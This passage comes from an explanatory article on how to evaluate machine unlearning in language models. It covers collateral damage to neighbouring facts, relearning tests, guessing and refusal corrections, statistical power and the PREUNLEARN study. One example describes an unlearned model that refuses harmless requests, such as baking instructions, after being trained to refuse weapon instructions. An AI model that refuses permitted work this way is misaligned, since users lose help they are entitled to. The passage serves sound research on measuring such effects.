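| Excess recovery | The gain on suppressed words against the gain on pairs the person never learned, after the same relearning |
| Rebound | People who suppressed the words against people who learned them but never suppressed them, after the same delay |

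Pairs that a person never learned are only a rough equivalent of the retrained reference, because the person learned the rest of the list alongside the suppressed words.

### Neighbours and baseline items

The experimenter should choose neighbours before unlearning and sort them into bands by distance from the target, as Rinberg and colleagues did for the ripple curve. To compare bands fairly, the items in them must also be similarly difficult. If the facts closest to the target are obscure, the model may have learned them weakly, and any disturbance will damage them more.

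One remedy is to match the bands on the original model's accuracy and on the form of the questions. Another is to rotate the items, as think/no-think experiments do with their word lists. The experimenter divides the facts into several sets and unlearns a different set in each fresh copy of the model, so every fact is a target in one copy, a neighbour in another and a baseline item in a third.

Researchers disagree about how to measure distance from the forgotten material. They can compare texts with a separate language model, compare the target model's own representations before unlearning, count links between articles, or work out which facts imply which. These measures can rank the same neighbours differently. Rinberg and colleagues note that gradient-based unlearning may suppress knowledge of two researchers together because their names often appear in the same texts, even if their work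 is unrelated. A measure based on subject matter would place them far apart and make the damage look random.

A correlation between closeness and damage also doesn't establish what causes the damage, because close neighbours tend to share vocabulary, sources and sentence forms with the target. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed and varying only how much structure the target and the retained knowledge share inside the model. It notes that earlier studies varied the data or the method instead, so other differences could have produced their results. Most experimenters can't control a model's internal structure this way, but they can measure distance in two ways in the original model and check whether the curve has the same shape with both.

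### New wordings, doses and delays

Each target fact needs independent probes as well as the same probe. These can include paraphrases, reversed questions, and problems that require the fact as an intermediate step. Dorna and colleagues cite *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, which found that simple paraphrasing could raise unlearned models' scores tenfold. The original model and the reference should answer the new questions too, since some wordings are easier or harder for any model.

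Results from a single strength of unlearning are hard to interpret because stronger unlearning usually increases both the intended forgetting and the off-target damage. Psychologists vary the number of suppression attempts. Researchers can similarly save the model at several stages of unlearning and compare methods at equal forgetting. In the invented example, they would measure each method's damage at the stage where accuracy on the target reaches the reference's 28%.

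Delay, which for a stored model means further training, needs similar treatment, with tests after several amounts of it. At least three kinds of training are useful:

1. Unrelated text, which shows whether any change to the weights disturbs the suppression.
2. Neighbours, which show whether repairing the damage brings back the target.
3. Other facts from the forget set, which show whether relearning part of the target restores the rest.

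Every test of an unlearned model can start from a fresh copy. A memory test gives people practice that can affect later tests, so a study of people should assign a separate group to each delay.

In their survey, Xu and colleagues recommend setting acceptable limits before the test and separately scoring the target's remaining influence, the abilities the model should retain, and any other changes. A model passes only if it meets every limit at every delay. This prevents a good average from compensating for one failure, but somebody still has to decide how much damage is acceptable.

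### Guessing and refusals

Multiple-choice scores include correct guesses. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, the share it knows is

$$k=\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

where *p* is its accuracy and *g* the score from guessing (25% with four options). In the example, accuracies on neighbours of 85%, 73% and 82% become 80%, 64% and 76%. Collateral forgetting rises from 9 points to 12, because guessing had hidden a quarter of it.

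The assumption that guesses are spread evenly across the options often fails. When Rinberg and colleagues gave people four-option questions of the kind used in RippleBench, people who had not seen the relevant facts still got 46–48% right, compared with 71–76% for those who had. Non-experts could plausibly answer these questions, so some people will have known the answers already and others will have ruled out unlikely options. With a reference model retrained without the target data, there is no need to assume a guessing rate, because its score directly measures how well a model can do without that data. Shuffling the options and averaging over several orders also helps if unlearning has changed which letter the model tends to choose.

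Refusals cause the opposite problem, since they make knowledge look lost when the model may still have it. Suppose two models each answer 30% of the target questions correctly. The first answers the rest incorrectly, and the second refuses to answer them. Their accuracy is equal, but only the first behaves as a model without the knowledge might. The simplest solution is to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

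The difference between refusal and lost knowledge also matters for neighbouring topics. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text, and reports their refusal rate separately from the quality of their answers. Its questions combine harmless features of the forget set's answers, such as step-by-step instructions, with harmless topics. A model that has learned to refuse instructions for making a weapon might also refuse instructions for baking bread. It would still know how to bake, so it would need a different remedy from a model that had lost that knowledge.

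Another solution is to measure probabilities instead of replies. Maini and colleagues defined the truth ratio for this purpose:

$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded right answer}}$$

One measure divides the average probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to the right answer, after adjusting each probability for the length of the answer. If the right answer has a probability of 20% and the wrong ones average 5%, the ratio is 0.25. If refusal training then makes all these answers a hundred times less probable, the ratio is still 0.25, which shows that the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the average wrong one.

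Dorna and colleagues checked how well 12 such measures detect knowledge, using 30 models that had learned a set of facts and 30 that had not. They calculated how often a randomly chosen model from the first group would score as more knowledgeable than one from the second. The truth ratio was the best, at 95%, compared with 79% for word overlap with the correct answer. It was less reliable in the relearning test, scoring only 0.43 on their capped ratio, which means that models that seemed to have forgotten by this measure often regained knowledge much faster than the reference. A relearning test is therefore still needed even when a measure detects current knowledge well.

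### How many questions are needed

The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent questions is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

RippleBench has at least 2,600 questions at each step of distance. At 70% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points.

The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. In the invented example, the neighbours score 82% in the reference model and 73% in the unlearned model. If each model answered a different set of 2,600 questions, the standard error of the 9-point difference would be about 1.2 points, so the damage would be easy to detect. With 100 questions each, the standard error would be 5.9 points, and the 95% interval would include zero. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the error, because a hard question lowers both scores.

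Excess recovery is noisier because it combines four scores. With 100 questions, its standard error in the example would be about 9 points, which is small enough to detect an excess of 33 points but too large to detect one of 10.

Real questions are rarely independent. RippleBench has five questions per article, and a model that has lost knowledge of an article's subject may get all five wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same article were 0.2, the standard error would rise from 0.9 to 1.2 points.

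Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If runs of the same method differ by a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 1.8 points, twice the error from 2,600 questions. Beyond a few thousand questions, computing power is therefore better used for more runs and more than one forget set.

Each person supplies far fewer answers than a neural network does, so an experiment needs many people. A study that compares two kinds of word within the same person needs roughly 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2, which is about the smallest in Clark and colleagues' range. Collateral forgetting may well be smaller than the effect on the suppressed words, in which case the study would need more participants.

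### Predicting damage before unlearning

Testing every neighbour after every run takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict where damage is likely. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to do this from the texts alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. For each set, they applied unlearning to a fresh copy of the model, then tested that copy on the passages from all 100 sets. As in the rotation described above, each set is the target once and serves as retained knowledge the rest of the time.

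They measured damage on three sets of passages: the forget set, other passages on the same subject, and passages on different subjects. Their main measure was perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a text lower probability. For one combination of method and model, gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they also used multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Layer | Perplexity after unlearning, as a multiple of its earlier value | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
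|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.0 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.5 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Different subjects | 2.3 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

For both models and all three methods tested, perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on different subjects. The size of the rise depended heavily on the method. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity on the forget set by almost 13, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity on that set by at most 1.65 in either model.

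To compare damage across forget sets, Su and colleagues divide the damage to an evaluation set *e* by the damage to the forget set *f*:

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the evaluation set was damaged as much as the target. The formula gives 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for different subjects, using the averages in the table. The damage appears to spread much less when measured by accuracy, which fell on these two layers by only 39% and 30% as much as on the forget set. Perplexity depends on every word of a passage, including those that reflect style or belong to common phrases, so it can rise without the model losing facts.

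Su and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original model, not with one retrained without the 50 passages. That is reasonable for the outer two layers, because removing the passages from training would barely change the results there. It is less suitable for the forget set, because a model never trained on those passages might still have learned most of their content from other sources. Some of the damage they count as intended may therefore be excessive.

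To predict ρ, they described each pair of forget set and evaluation set with 80 numbers, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They trained three kinds of statistical model on these numbers and tested them only on subjects left out of the training. Distance between the two sets was the strongest single predictor, and evaluation sets further from the forget set were damaged less.

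The accuracy of the predictions is unclear because the reported results are hard to reconcile. Su and colleagues report rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL and at least 0.51 for NPO. But in a further comparison on Llama, which left out subjects in the same way, the correlations were only 0.54, 0.59 and 0.56. In that comparison, the average embeddings alone gave 0.43, 0.60 and 0.35, so the other features improved predictions for gradient ascent and NPO but not for UNDIAL.

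Even the lower correlations would help in deciding which neighbours to test first or add to the retain set. However, fitting the statistical models took 90 earlier unlearning runs for each combination of model and method, so the prediction would be worthwhile for a company that handles many removal requests, but not for one that plans a single run.

Su and colleagues did not train any of the unlearned models further, so nobody knows whether the same features would predict recovery. In the linear unit, damage and recovery both depend on overlap, which gives some reason to expect that they would.
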